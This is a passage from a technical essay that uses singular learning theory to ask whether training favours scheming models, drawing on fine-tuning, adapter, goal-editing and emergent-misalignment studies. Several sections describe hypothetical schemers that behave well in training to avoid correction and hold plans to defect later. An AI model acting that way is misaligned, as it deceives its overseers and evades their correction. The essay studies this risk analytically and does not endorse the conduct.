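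A goal could work like this gate if it determined which other parts of the network have to be accurate. For example, a schemer might need careful reasoning about training to perform well, while the same reasoning made no difference to the loss of a model with the intended goal. No one has shown that goals act this way in real networks, but the k/2 bound doesn't rule it out. Even a perfect goal slot wouldn't, because the other weights can have the same values under both goals and still differ in how freely they can vary. To cap the coefficient difference Δλ at k/2, we have to assume that the other weights have the same restricted coefficient under both goals, and that freeing the pointer never lowers it.

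### Shorter is not always simpler

The estimates of a goal's size count parameters or bits, but λ also depends on how well a solution tolerates errors. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) works out this dependence for Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a table of instructions. In its model, a second machine runs the program by reading the table from a tape, with a small probability of misreading each entry. Those probabilities are continuous parameters, so every program has a loss and a learning coefficient.

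Suppose that a program still gives the right answer after any C misreadings. A wrong answer then takes at least C + 1 of them. If each misreading has a probability of about w, the probability of a wrong answer is of order w^(C+1). The loss behaves like the square of that, so it is very flat near w = 0. Murfet and Troiani prove that if J is the set of misreadings that the program tolerates in this way, and d_J is their number, the restricted coefficient satisfies

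λ_J ≤ d_J / (2(C + 1))

When the program tolerates no errors, C is 0 and each parameter adds at most 1/2 to the learning coefficient, as usual. That maximum falls to 1/4 if the program tolerates any single error.

Murfet and Troiani's worked example is a program that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. It has 30 possible misreadings. They ran it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters and found that 24 of the misreadings do no harm on their own. If only those 24 can occur, the restricted coefficient is at most 6, compared with an upper bound of 12 from counting parameters. If all 30 can occur, the loss curves in only four independent directions.

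The bound does not show that adding error correction to a program lowers its full coefficient, and Murfet and Troiani make no such claim. Correcting errors takes extra instructions, which the machine can also misread, and nothing can correct a misreading in the final step.

If something similar holds for neural networks, a pointer's length is a poor guide to its restricted coefficient. A pointer of 80 parameters that tolerates any single error would have a restricted coefficient of at most 20, while a fragile pointer of 50 parameters could have one of 25, so the longer pointer would be the simpler one. This is an analogy, since the theorem covers only Turing machines, but it does mean that a schemer with a shorter goal need not have a smaller λ.

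The number of bits needed to describe a model can also be entirely separate from λ. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect λ with the Solomonoff distribution, which scores a sequence of data by summing over all the programs that would produce it, with more weight on shorter programs. For a broad class of models, they prove that the code length this implies is at most the model's free energy plus a bounded term. The length of the model's description goes into the bounded term, which doesn't grow with the data, while λ multiplies log n in the free energy.

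A goal could likewise reduce the volume by a constant factor. Suppose a pointer consists of 50 weights, each of which only needs to have the right sign. Small changes to these weights leave the loss unchanged, so the weights add nothing to λ. But only one of the 2^50 combinations of signs picks out the right concept, which reduces the volume by a factor of about 10^15 at every tolerance. This reduction appears in the constant c of the volume law, not in the exponent. Carlsmith's 50-bit label resembles a set of 50 signs at least as much as it resembles 50 finely tuned numbers, so its contribution to λ could be anything from 0 to 25.

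### The case for approximate shares

Adding up shares may still be reasonable if a network consists of parts that hardly interact. In one informal picture, a trained network is a collection of circuits that each provide evidence about the right answer. If the pieces of evidence are independent, each circuit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by some factor, so the improvements in log-odds add. Each circuit also has a complexity, which is minus the logarithm of the fraction of weight settings that implement it. If the circuits use separate weights, those fractions multiply and the complexities add. A circuit for the goal would then have a definite share of the total complexity.

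In this picture, the complexities of circuits add up at a given tolerance, but a circuit's learning coefficient is a ratio of its complexity to the improvement it brings on the logarithmic scale. As the tolerance loosens, the circuits with the most complexity relative to their contribution drop out first. It therefore makes more sense here to speak of a goal's share of complexity than of its share of λ.

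Bushnaq and colleagues analysed an idealised network of two modules that work in parallel, with separate inputs and outputs. Its effective parameter count is low, and rises only slightly if the modules interact through a single variable. This is encouraging for treating the goal as a module. However, the analysis needs three groups of weights: those in the first module, those in the second, and those that could connect them. The connecting weights belong to neither module, so the division is not clean even in this idealised case.

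Murfet and Troiani describe a similar pattern in programs that first sort their inputs into two kinds and then handle each kind with a separate set of instructions. A misreading in one set can't affect inputs that the other set handles, so the two sets don't interact in the curvature of the loss. The sorting instructions can interact with both. A goal is probably more like the sorting instructions than like either set, because it steers what the other parts do. If so, additivity is least likely to hold for goals, whose share we want to know.

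### Shares of what?

Even if the contributions do add, the size of a share depends on which total we use. Suppose a pointer of 50 parameters adds the full 25 to the λ of a network with d = 1 trillion weights. We could compare the 50 parameters with d, or compare the 25 with either λ or the network's total degeneracy, d/2 − λ, which is how far λ falls below its maximum.

| λ as a fraction of its maximum | Share of parameters | Share of λ | Share of degeneracy |
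|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 20 billion | 1 in 20 billion | 1 in 200 million |
| 50% | 1 in 20 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 20 billion | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 20 billion |
| 0.01% | 1 in 20 billion | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20 billion |

We don't know which row describes a real language model. Hitchcock and Hoogland note in *From Global to Local* (2025) that exact values of λ are available only for special cases such as deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their input by a matrix.

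The share of parameters is the easiest to calculate and probably the least meaningful. Adding another trillion weights that do nothing would halve it, and would also lower the share of degeneracy, without changing λ or anything the network does. So a figure like 1 in 20 billion partly reflects how oversized the network is.

Idle weights don't affect the share of λ, and in a very degenerate network that share can be much larger than the share of parameters. In the last row it is 10,000 times larger, though still tiny. For the pointer to make up 1% of λ, λ would have to be 2,500, which is one 200-millionth of its maximum. A λ that low is hard to believe for a model that has learned as much as a large language model.

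The difference in λ between two goals, Δλ, doesn't depend on which total we divide by. Two solutions in the same network have the same d, so if one has a λ that is 25 higher, its degeneracy is 25 lower.

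## Arguments that a goal cannot be separated from the rest of the network

Within a single solution, a pointer of k parameters adds at most k/2 to λ. The same limit applies to the difference between two goals only if the rest of the network is equally free to vary under both. This condition is most plausible if the network has a goal slot, but several writers argue that ordinary training won't produce one.

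### Goal realism and goal reductionism

The best-known argument against the idea of a separate goal slot is in Belrose and Pope (2024), *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They mainly dispute the argument that training will probably produce schemers because so many different goals lead to scheming. They think this argument depends on the principle of indifference, which they reject. That principle gives every possible outcome the same probability when nothing favours one over another.

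Some philosophers, including Michael Huemer, accept a restricted version of the principle of indifference. Huemer would apply it only to explanatorily fundamental variables, meaning those that explain the other variables in play. If a model's goal sits in a slot separate from the rest of the network and explains everything the model does, someone could still spread probability evenly over possible goals. Belrose and Pope therefore also need to argue that models have no such slot.

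"Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" uses the name "goal realism" for the view that goals are fundamental to explaining behaviour. It argues instead for goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals is just a way of classifying patterns of behaviour. On this view, a network learns many rules of thumb that different contexts trigger, and people may or may not find it useful to describe these as the pursuit of a goal. The paper points out that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour changes in at least one possible situation, since a change that never showed in any situation would have no practical consequences. It takes this as a sign that behaviour is more basic than goals.

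Reductionism is a weaker objection to premise 2 than it might seem. A reductionist can still compare a network that keeps behaving well after training with one that acts against its developers when it has the opportunity. Each pattern of behaviour occupies some region of parameter space, so Δλ is still defined. But a reductionist can't work out Δλ from the length of a goal's description. If no part of the network holds the goal, counting the parameters in a pointer doesn't give even an upper limit.

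Belrose and Pope also argue that realism fails for systems with an explicit internal objective. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes N plans, a classifier estimates how likely each plan is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Even for a huge N, they expect the system to pick plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than plans to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery. What the system pursues in practice depends on both the language model and the classifier.

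This is a good reason not to infer a system's goal from one component. It is weaker as an objection to premise 2, because someone could replace the classifier without changing the language model, and the two versions of the system would then differ only in the classifier's weights.

On the reductionist view, an AI's goals are easy to predict because training makes the model imitate the behaviour in its data. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, compared with Carlsmith's 25%. But they acknowledge that training data can contain contradictory patterns, and that nobody knows which will dominate in unfamiliar situations. Those are the situations where a schemer would behave differently from a model with the intended goal.

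### The cost of a goal slot

Belrose and Pope argue on empirical grounds that giving a network a separate goal slot makes it perform worse, since training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable modules. They rely on Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) for the explanation.

Millidge starts from an agent with three parts: a world model that predicts the consequences of actions, a reward function that ranks them, and a planner that picks the best. Any part could be replaced without changing the others. But planning from scratch at every step takes too much computation, so practical systems amortise it by doing most of the computation during training and storing the results, either as a policy (what to do in each situation) or as a value function (how good each situation is). These results depend on the reward function,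 so a policy learned for one reward function may be very bad for another.

The world model can become specialised too. If a network learns only from reward, it picks up just the information that helps it earn that reward. A fully separable agent has to keep information that it doesn't need for its current goal but might need for another. Millidge therefore places full separation at one end of a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency, with humans and large networks somewhere along it.

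Millidge discusses agents that can switch goals while they run, and distinguishes this from the claim that someone could build an agent with any given goal. A comparison of volumes requires only the second claim, because two networks with different goals can both exist in parameter space even if no small edit turns one into the other. Amortisation could, however, make k much larger. If 1% of the weights in a trillion-parameter network depended on its goal, k would be 10 billion and the limit on Δλ would be 5 billion instead of 25, even if the remaining weights were equally free under both goals.

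The point about world models probably applies less to language models. Predicting text rewards knowledge of almost everything, and most of that learning happens before developers train the model to pursue anything. A schemer and a well-meaning model also go through the same training tasks, so the same information is useful to both.

### Two agents with the same map

A thought experiment shows that the number of weights that depend on a goal can be a poor measure of Δλ. Two delivery robots work on an open warehouse floor of 32 by 32 squares (1,024 in total). They move one square at a time and share a map of the floor as their world model.

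The first robot has a goal slot. Two weights hold the row and column of its destination, and it searches the map for a route on every trip. The second robot has a value function tuned to its goal. It stores one weight for each square, equal to the number of steps from that square to the destination. It always moves to a neighbouring square with a lower number, which takes almost no computation. Suppose the loss for each robot is a sum of squared errors in these weights, so each weight adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient λ.

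If the destination moves one square east, one weight changes in the first robot and all 1,024 change in the second, because every square is now exactly one step nearer to the destination or further from it. But λ stays the same in both robots, since the second needs 1,024 exact numbers for either destination.

The result is different if the new goal has more structure, such as visiting two places in order. The first robot then needs two more weights, and the second needs a whole new set of distances.

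| | Robot with a goal slot | Robot with stored distances |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that hold the goal | 2 | 1,024 |
| Their contribution to λ | 1 | 512 |
| Weights that change if the destination moves one square east | 1 | 1,024 |
| Δλ between those two destinations | 0 | 0 |
| Δλ between one stop and two stops | 1 | 512 |

So a goal can affect every weight outside the map without changing the learning coefficient λ. But when two goals differ in complexity, spreading the goal through the network can multiply the difference, in this case by 512.

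Schemers and well-meaning models have to do the same things in training. Suppose the second robot secretly aims to maximise hydrogen and makes deliveries only to avoid correction. It still needs the correct distances to the delivery point, so those 1,024 weights have the same values as in an honest robot. Shortcuts tuned to the training task therefore cancel out when the two robots are compared, whichever goal they serve. Shortcuts for making hydrogen wouldn't cancel out, but training never tests them and so doesn't select for them. Millidge's reasoning also gives some reason to doubt that the hydrogen goal would survive, because a network that kept the habit of delivering but lost the reason for it would do just as well in training.

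### Messy goals and extra machinery

Carlsmith distinguishes between clean and messy goal-directedness. In a clean system, a "goal-achieving engine" is separate from the goal slot and works toward whatever goal the slot holds. In a messy one, goals are tangled up with the means of achieving them, as they seem to be in people. Carlsmith relates messiness to being "sphex-ish", after the Sphex wasp, which inspects its nest again each time an experimenter moves its prey. Becoming less sphex-ish doesn't always help a mind that has limited resources and meets a limited range of situations, so Carlsmith thinks that even somewhat superhuman AIs may stay fairly messy. That wouldn't make them safe, since humans are messy and still seek power.

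Messiness, like amortisation, increases the number of weights that depend on the goal, but it needn't increase λ in proportion. If a messy network has many overlapping rules of thumb that compensate when one fails, each weight can vary more freely than a weight in a short, exact pointer. It is then hard to predict whether messiness would raise or lower Δλ.

A schemer's extra reasoning about playing along has a more definite effect. Whether it adds to λ depends on how much the training loss is affected when the reasoning goes wrong:

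- If the schemer fails to conclude that it should play along, it does badly in training. The weights behind that conclusion are therefore constrained and can add to λ.
- The routine that decides when to defect has only one right answer during training, which is "not yet". Its weights are constrained just enough to prevent false alarms.
- Plans for what to do after defecting never run in training. The weights that hold them can vary freely and add nothing.

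The first two items make schemers more complex than well-meaning models, by an unknown amount. The extra tastes and rules of thumb that come with valuing a task for its own sake would work against this difference by making well-meaning models more complex.

The third item shows a limitation of using λ here. If the weights behind a schemer's plans can vary without affecting the training loss, then much of the low-loss region around a schemer consists of networks whose plans no longer work, and some of these may not be schemers at all. To count only the networks that still scheme, we would need a behavioural loss that covers situations outside training. Under that loss, the plans would also restrict the weights and so reduce the low-loss volume.

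### The case for changeable goals

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Belrose and Pope that at least some people plainly have internal goals, and that reductionism doesn't make this any less true. He argued that some change to a person's brain would make that person coherently pursue something else, even though it isn't clear that the brain has anything like a goal slot. People also scheme, he added, even when they have been selected for good behaviour. Carlsmith similarly replied that a person buys a plane ticket to New York because they want to go there and can see that the ticket will get them there, and that an explanation without the goal omits something real. Belrose and Pope's side answered that they hadn't meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals.

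These replies defend the possibility of schemers, but not premise 2. Nobody knows how much a brain would have to change to give someone a different goal. If human goals can be changed without being in a slot, then a model could have a goal, and scheme for it, while the goal's parameters were spread through much of the network.

Greenblatt also sketched a model with a separate slot for its goal, which is a list of M weights. The model generates possible actions and uses a world model to predict the consequences of each as a list of M numbers. It multiplies these numbers by the weights, adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total. Training adjusts only the weights in the goal, so Δλ between two goals can be at most M/2, or 5,000 for 10,000 predictions. Even here, the world model has to receive the goal as an input, because it has to predict the model's own later actions.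 If training also adjusted the world model, the goal could affect that part of the network too.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) argues more directly for slots in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*. Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that accepts any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan. A compact method of this kind needs fewer parameters than a separate solution for every problem, so it fills more of parameter space and training is more likely to find it. Such a search breaks a big problem into smaller ones and solves each in turn, so it has to accept new goals constantly.

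Wentworth also thinks that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal, which weakens the argument about computing resources. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls and heading in the direction that reduces the straight-line distance works reasonably well for any destination. A warehouse robot could use the same method to plan quickly without storing 1,024 distances for each goal. Belrose and Pope are right that developers train networks as a whole, but evolution also shaped organisms as a whole, and Wentworth points out that they ended up very modular.

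In a comment on Wentworth's post, Ivan Vendrov accepted much of this but noted that a search that calls itself on smaller problems suits networks with loops, which standard language models lack. This matters less for models that write out long chains of reasoning, since the text they write is fed back in as input and can act as a loop. A bigger problem for premise 2 is that a network could have a separate place for subgoals without having one for the terminal goal. Something has to choose which subgoals to pursue, and that part could be as messy as Carlsmith suggests.

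### Description length without a slot

Hubinger's reply to Belrose and Pope was about how to count. Belrose and Pope had compared the argument for schemers with an obviously bad argument that networks should never generalise. In their example, a network learns four-digit addition from 992 of 100 million possible problems. Almost all functions that fit those 992 problems get most of the others wrong, yet networks trained this way do generalise.

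Hubinger answered that the count should have been of programs or parameter settings rather than functions. A simple function has many more implementations than a complicated one, because a short program leaves room for extra code that does nothing. Counting implementations therefore predicts that networks will generalise, and Hubinger thinks it still gives reasons to worry about schemers.

Belrose objected that training adjusts the parameters of a network of fixed size and doesn't search through programs of different lengths. A correct calculation would weight each parameter setting by its probability at initialisation, and Belrose would no longer call that a counting argument. Hubinger was happy to count over real parameter space, but thought nobody understood it well enough to do so.

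The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, since both accept that what matters is how much of parameter space each kind of model fills. Measuring that doesn't require the goal to be stored in a separate part of the network, and neither does measuring the description length of a whole model. That assumption is needed only when someone subtracts the world model and the planner and treats what remains as the goal, as Hubinger does in his earlier three-part analysis.

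If the goal has no slot of its own, the small estimates for Δλ hold only if different goals' contributions to λ cancel almost exactly. Structure spread through the network may be equally large for every goal, as it was for the two warehouse destinations, and there are good reasons to expect a lot of cancellation between models that behave identically in training. But suppose a billion weights depend on the goal and contribute 500 million to λ. If the contributions for two goals differ by just 0.1%, Δλ is 500,000, which is 20,000 times the maximum for a 50-parameter pointer. The argument from spreading also doesn't determine whether the schemer or the well-meaning model would have the smaller coefficient.

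## Where training writes a change of behaviour, and how few numbers can carry it

If a model has no dedicated place for storing a goal, the number of weights that depend on the goal could be anything from a few dozen to several billion. Fine-tuning experiments, in which researchers train a finished language model further on a narrower task, give some evidence about both extremes. Researchers in some experiments let training adjust only a handful of numbers and check how much the behaviour still changes, while others leave every weight free and record which ones change.

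### A change that fits in 13 numbers

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest successful change so far. Before training, a Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion weights solved 76% of GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems. Training 13 numbers by reinforcement learning raised this to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions word by word, reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

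The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is about four times Carlsmith's 50-bit pointer.

The method is a reduced form of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the most common kind of adapter. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, BA. The number of columns in B limits the rank of the change, which is the number of independent directions in which it acts. Even at rank 1, LoRA needs about 3 million trainable numbers for a model of 8 billion weights. Morris and colleagues get far below that in four steps:

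1. They factor each frozen matrix W into a product UΣVᵀ, which sorts the directions in which W acts by strength, and keep the two strongest.
2. They place a small 2 × 2 matrix R between these fixed factors, so the layer now uses W + UΣRVᵀ.
3. They build R as a sum v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …, where each P is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the multipliers v.
4. They make many weight matrices share the same multipliers.

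The model has 196 matrices to adapt. If each group of 16 shares one multiplier, 13 multipliers cover them all. Groups of four need 49, a size the team also tested. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) goes further in its own version and ties all 196 matrices to one shared list of multipliers, so each trained number changes the weights of many matrices at once.

The gain on GSM8K depends on how one measures the starting point. Elsewhere in the same paper, the same model starts at 88.2%, a figure from another team's evaluation, and reaches 91.8% with 13 numbers, a gain of less than 4 points instead of 15. The average over six maths benchmarks, most of them harder than GSM8K, is better evidence. Training 13 numbers raised it from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%, so the 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the full gain.

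Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Other experiments fit this explanation. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train lists of numbers added to a model's internal activations. The list for the last layer mostly made the model more likely to open its answer with words such as "To" or "Step". *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that models with similar lists matched the maths performance of fully trained models, and concludes that reinforcement learning amplifies skills the model already has.

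These results may not hold for other models or tasks. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models for the same performance, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may already have been trained on similar problems. They also tested only maths. But they found that larger models need fewer trained numbers, and they expect a handful to be enough for many tasks at a trillion parameters.

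*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) measured how few trainable numbers a model needs to learn a task when a fixed random projection spreads them over all of its weights. The paper calls this the intrinsic dimension. RoBERTa, an early language model, needed only 200 numbers to reach 90% of full performance on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Larger models tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions.

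### A change that reaches almost every matrix

The change looks very different when training can adjust every weight. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models before and after training with seven algorithms, which it groups under reinforcement learning. Some reward correct answers and others train on human preferences. Between 5% and 30% of the weights changed, which in a trillion-parameter model would be 50 to 300 billion. Nearly every weight matrix changed to a similar degree, and the average rank of the changes was over 99% of the maximum. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

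The weights that changed during training seem to be the ones that mattered. When the team repeated two of the training runs with all the other weights frozen, the models performed at least as well as the originals and ended up with almost the same weights.

The contrast with supervised fine-tuning depends mainly on the training data. In one case, supervised training on correct answers that the model had written itself left 91% of the weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. A model needs less adjustment to learn from text similar to what it would already have written.

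Rounding also hides many small changes. Most of these models store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is lost in this format. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test suited to bfloat16 and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged. When they raised the learning rate enough for the changes to survive rounding, most of the apparent sparsity vanished, so the number of weights that change depends partly on how computers store them.

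Five training runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms changed more of the same weights than chance would predict. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model influences where the visible changes occur. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that most updates fall in the middle layers, while Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread evenly across the network.

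Rank also counts a very faint direction the same as a strong one, so the figure of 99% does not show that most directions matter. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to keep only the strongest direction of change in each matrix and scale it up to the size of the whole change. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), earlier work found that a model changed only along these directions reasons almost as well as the fully trained one. A change of almost full rank can therefore get most of its effect on reasoning from a single direction in each matrix.

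### Degrees of freedom, weights touched and λ

These findings are compatible because they are about different quantities: the number of degrees of freedom in a change, meaning how many numbers someone would have to choose to specify it, and the number of weights it alters. Neither quantity is the change's contribution to λ.

For the warehouse robot with stored distances, the degrees of freedom in a change, the number of weights it alters and Δλ are very different. When the robot's destination moves one square east, each of its 1,024 stored distances goes up or down by exactly 1. An engineer could multiply this pattern of pluses and minuses by a single trainable number t and add the result to the stored distances, so that moving t from 0 to 1 moves the destination. The change has one degree of freedom and alters 1,024 weights. If only t can vary, the loss is 1,024(t − 1)² and the learning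 coefficient is 1/2, but Δλ is still 0 when all the weights can vary.

| | Warehouse robot | 13-number adapter | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers that training can adjust | 1 | 13 | All the weights |
| Weights that change | 1,024 | Nearly all those in 196 matrices | 5% to 30%, after rounding |
| Coefficient when only those numbers vary | 1/2 | At most 6.5 | λ of the whole network |
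| Change in λ of the whole network | 0 | Not measured | Not measured |

The 6.5 comes from the general limit of k/2, which doesn't apply to Δλ, the difference in learning coefficient between the model before the change and the model after it. Thirteen numbers that steer a whole language model could in principle act like the gate in the 1,001-weight network and change how precisely many other weights have to be set.

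We might still learn something about λ for the whole network from a small adapter. In a d-dimensional space, a random slice with k dimensions will generally meet a smooth set of solutions only if that set has at least d − k dimensions, just as a random line through a room always hits a wall, the floor or the ceiling but almost never hits a taut string. If the slice does meet the set, the loss can generally rise in at most k independent directions around the solutions, and in the simplest cases λ is at most k/2. If 200 random directions were enough to reach the lowest possible loss on a task, λ for that task alone would probably be 100 or less.

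The experiments don't meet this condition. Aghajanyan and colleagues required only 90% of full performance, and the weight settings that reach that level fill a region with some thickness. A slice with few dimensions can hit this region even when the exact solutions inside it are rare. Since λ describes behaviour as the tolerance shrinks to zero, the intrinsic dimension doesn't limit λ. The slice that Morris and colleagues used also isn't random, because they built it from the directions in which each matrix already acts most strongly.

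### Learning coefficients of adapters

Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, studied directly whether the size of an adapter determines its learning coefficient. An adapter of rank r on a matrix with m rows and d columns has r(m + d) trainable numbers. Because many pairs of A and B have the same product, r² of these dimensions are redundant. If the task needs a change of rank r, and every difference between possible changes shows up in the data, the coefficient is

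λ = r(m + d − r)/2

A rank-8 adapter for a 768 × 768 matrix has 12,288 numbers, and the formula gives 6,112, a little under half.

The frozen network can make the true coefficient λ much smaller. A change to one matrix affects the output only through the signals that enter that layer and the output's sensitivity to what leaves it. If the adapter can change the matrix in some way that doesn't alter the output on any input, λ is lower.

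In a small example from the paper, a rank-1 adapter on a 2 × 2 matrix has four trainable numbers, a₁ and a₂ in A and b₁ and b₂ in B. The task requires a change of 1 in the top left entry and 0 elsewhere. If all four entries affect the output, λ is 3/2. If the frozen network makes the top right entry irrelevant, a₂ can take any value and λ falls to 1, even though the adapter is the same size.

Ferry and colleagues then estimated the coefficient for rank-8 adapters on RoBERTa, one matrix at a time, on a task that scores how similar two sentences are. All the estimates were below 256, about 4% of the 6,112 the formula gives, and they varied widely between layers even though every adapter had the same number of parameters. Part of the gap probably comes from the small dataset. With 512 training examples, the loss can curve in at most 512 directions, which together add at most 256 to the coefficient.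 More data might raise the estimates.

An adapter's size gives an upper limit on its coefficient, but not the coefficient. The theory also covers only one adapted layer at a time and treats the output as a linear function of the change. In an experiment with rotated handwritten digits, the error of this linear approximation eventually became about as large as the change in output being approximated. The theory therefore can't give the coefficient of an adapter whose 13 numbers act on 196 matrices together. Since everything outside the adapter stays frozen, even an exact value would be a restricted coefficient and not a share of λ.

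Adapter size can be linked to complexity without λ. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the method of Morris and colleagues to compress what a model has learned into very few numbers, which allows a tighter guarantee about how well the model will do on new problems. But the guarantee is about task performance, and a schemer can perform as well as a well-meaning model.

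### The maze-solving network

Most of this evidence concerns skills and manner, not terminal goals. A model could get better at maths, or start its answers differently, in pursuit of any goal. The results therefore support premise 1 only by analogy. If a few numbers can bring out a skill the model already has, perhaps a few could also select one of its concepts as the goal to pursue.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied goals more directly, in a much smaller network of 3.5 million parameters that had learned to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose, three measures of distance predicted its destination 82% of the time, compared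 with 71% for always guessing the cheese. The network seems to have learned at least two goals, and which one it pursues depends on the maze.

About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels track where the cheese is. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. When the researchers replaced these channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese in another place, the network's preferred move at the point of choice changed in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network to the matching part of the maze.

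Editing one channel didn't always work. Editing all 11 worked slightly better, and actually moving the cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Mini and colleagues describe the goal representations as redundant, distributed and retargetable. This is an example of Greenblatt's suggestion that a goal might be easy to change even if the network has no slot for it.

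It is less clear that the edits change a goal. They mostly change where the network registers cheese, and a cheese-seeking network that goes to a false location is still seeking cheese. The researchers found that an edit that made the network ignore the cheese often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from it. Another edit strengthened the pull of the top right corner, which is closer to changing the balance between two goals. But applying that edit in reverse did not weaken the pull, as one would expect if a single variable controlled it. All these edits changed temporary activations, so they don't show how many weights hold either goal.

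Work on language models has so far looked at goals set by the task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a 20-billion-parameter model on navigating a grid. The target's approximate location could be decoded from the model's activations, but simple edits to those activations did not reliably change where the model went. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks for representations of sub-goals in programming tasks, such as merging the two halves of a sorted list. In both studies the model is given its overall aim, so neither tests what a model would pursue for its own sake.

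### Directions that control a model's character

A model's character is probably more closely related to its goals than its mathematical ability is. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) takes the difference between a model's average activations when it answers as its usual assistant self and when it plays other roles, which gives a direction in activation space. In three models, this direction was close to the main one along which all the roles varied. Traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" lie towards the assistant's end, and "subversive" and "enigmatic" lie towards the other.

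In large models, such a direction is a list of several thousand numbers. Adding a fixed list to the activations has the same effect as changing that many bias weights, which a layer adds to its output whatever the input. That number is in the range of the 10,000-number pointer, so if one such direction were enough to set a goal, premise 1 would hold comfortably.

However, a model may have more than one such direction. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computed the assistant direction separately in 31 languages and found that the directions differ, especially between English and languages with little training text. Pushing a model away from its assistant character along a language's own direction made it more likely to comply with harmful requests in that language than pushing it along the English direction did.

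*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) tested how such a direction relates to what training changes in the weights. The paper studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In Qwen2.5 models, Drake and Eberstadt found a direction that separates these answers from normal ones. Adding it to another model that shared only the same pretraining raised the rate of misaligned answers to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing it from a misaligned model cut the rate from 21% to 10%, so the direction contributes to the misbehaviour but does not account for all of it.

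The number of weights that training could adjust also affected what the model learned. A small adapter trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 3.4% of unrelated questions. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights on the same data, the rate was 0.3%, and the model's activations moved slightly away from the misaligned direction. They think the broad change of character is a shortcut that helps a small adapter fit the data, and that a model with all its weights free doesn't need it. This is a reason for caution about evidence from adapters in general, because a change that fits in a few numbers may not be the one ordinary training would make. The results come from one family of models, and some come from a single training run.

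Training all the weights on openly harmful medical advice produced broad misalignment, in about 24% of answers. Drake and Eberstadt tried to prevent this by pushing the activations away from the misaligned direction throughout training, but the rate rose to about 50%. Pushing in random directions did not raise it. With one direction blocked, training evidently produced the same behaviour through other changes to the weights.

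## Whether a small share makes the difference in volume negligible

Premise 3, that a tiny share of λ makes a negligible difference to what training selects, is false for an ideal Bayesian learner, because the odds between two solutions depend on the difference between their learning coefficients, not on the size of the rest of the network. Whether the premise holds for real training is harder to say, because that depends on when in training the goal forms and how closely gradient descent follows volume.

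### The odds between two solutions with equal loss

A region's unnormalised posterior weight is e^(−F), where F is its free energy. With Watanabe's formula for F, this becomes

weight ≈ c · e^(−nL) · n^(−λ)

where c stands for everything that does not grow with n. If solutions A and B have the same loss L, the middle factor is the same for both, and dividing one weight by the other leaves

odds of A against B ≈ (c_A/c_B) · n^(−Δλ)

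where Δλ is A's learning coefficient minus B's.

Anything that adds the same amount to both networks' learning coefficients cancels out of the odds between them. Suppose A has a coefficient of 35 and B has one of 10. Apart from the constants, the odds of A against B are n^(−25). If both networks also had a world model that added 100 billion to each coefficient, the difference of 25 would fall from about 70% of A's coefficient to one part in four billion, but the odds would still be n^(−25).

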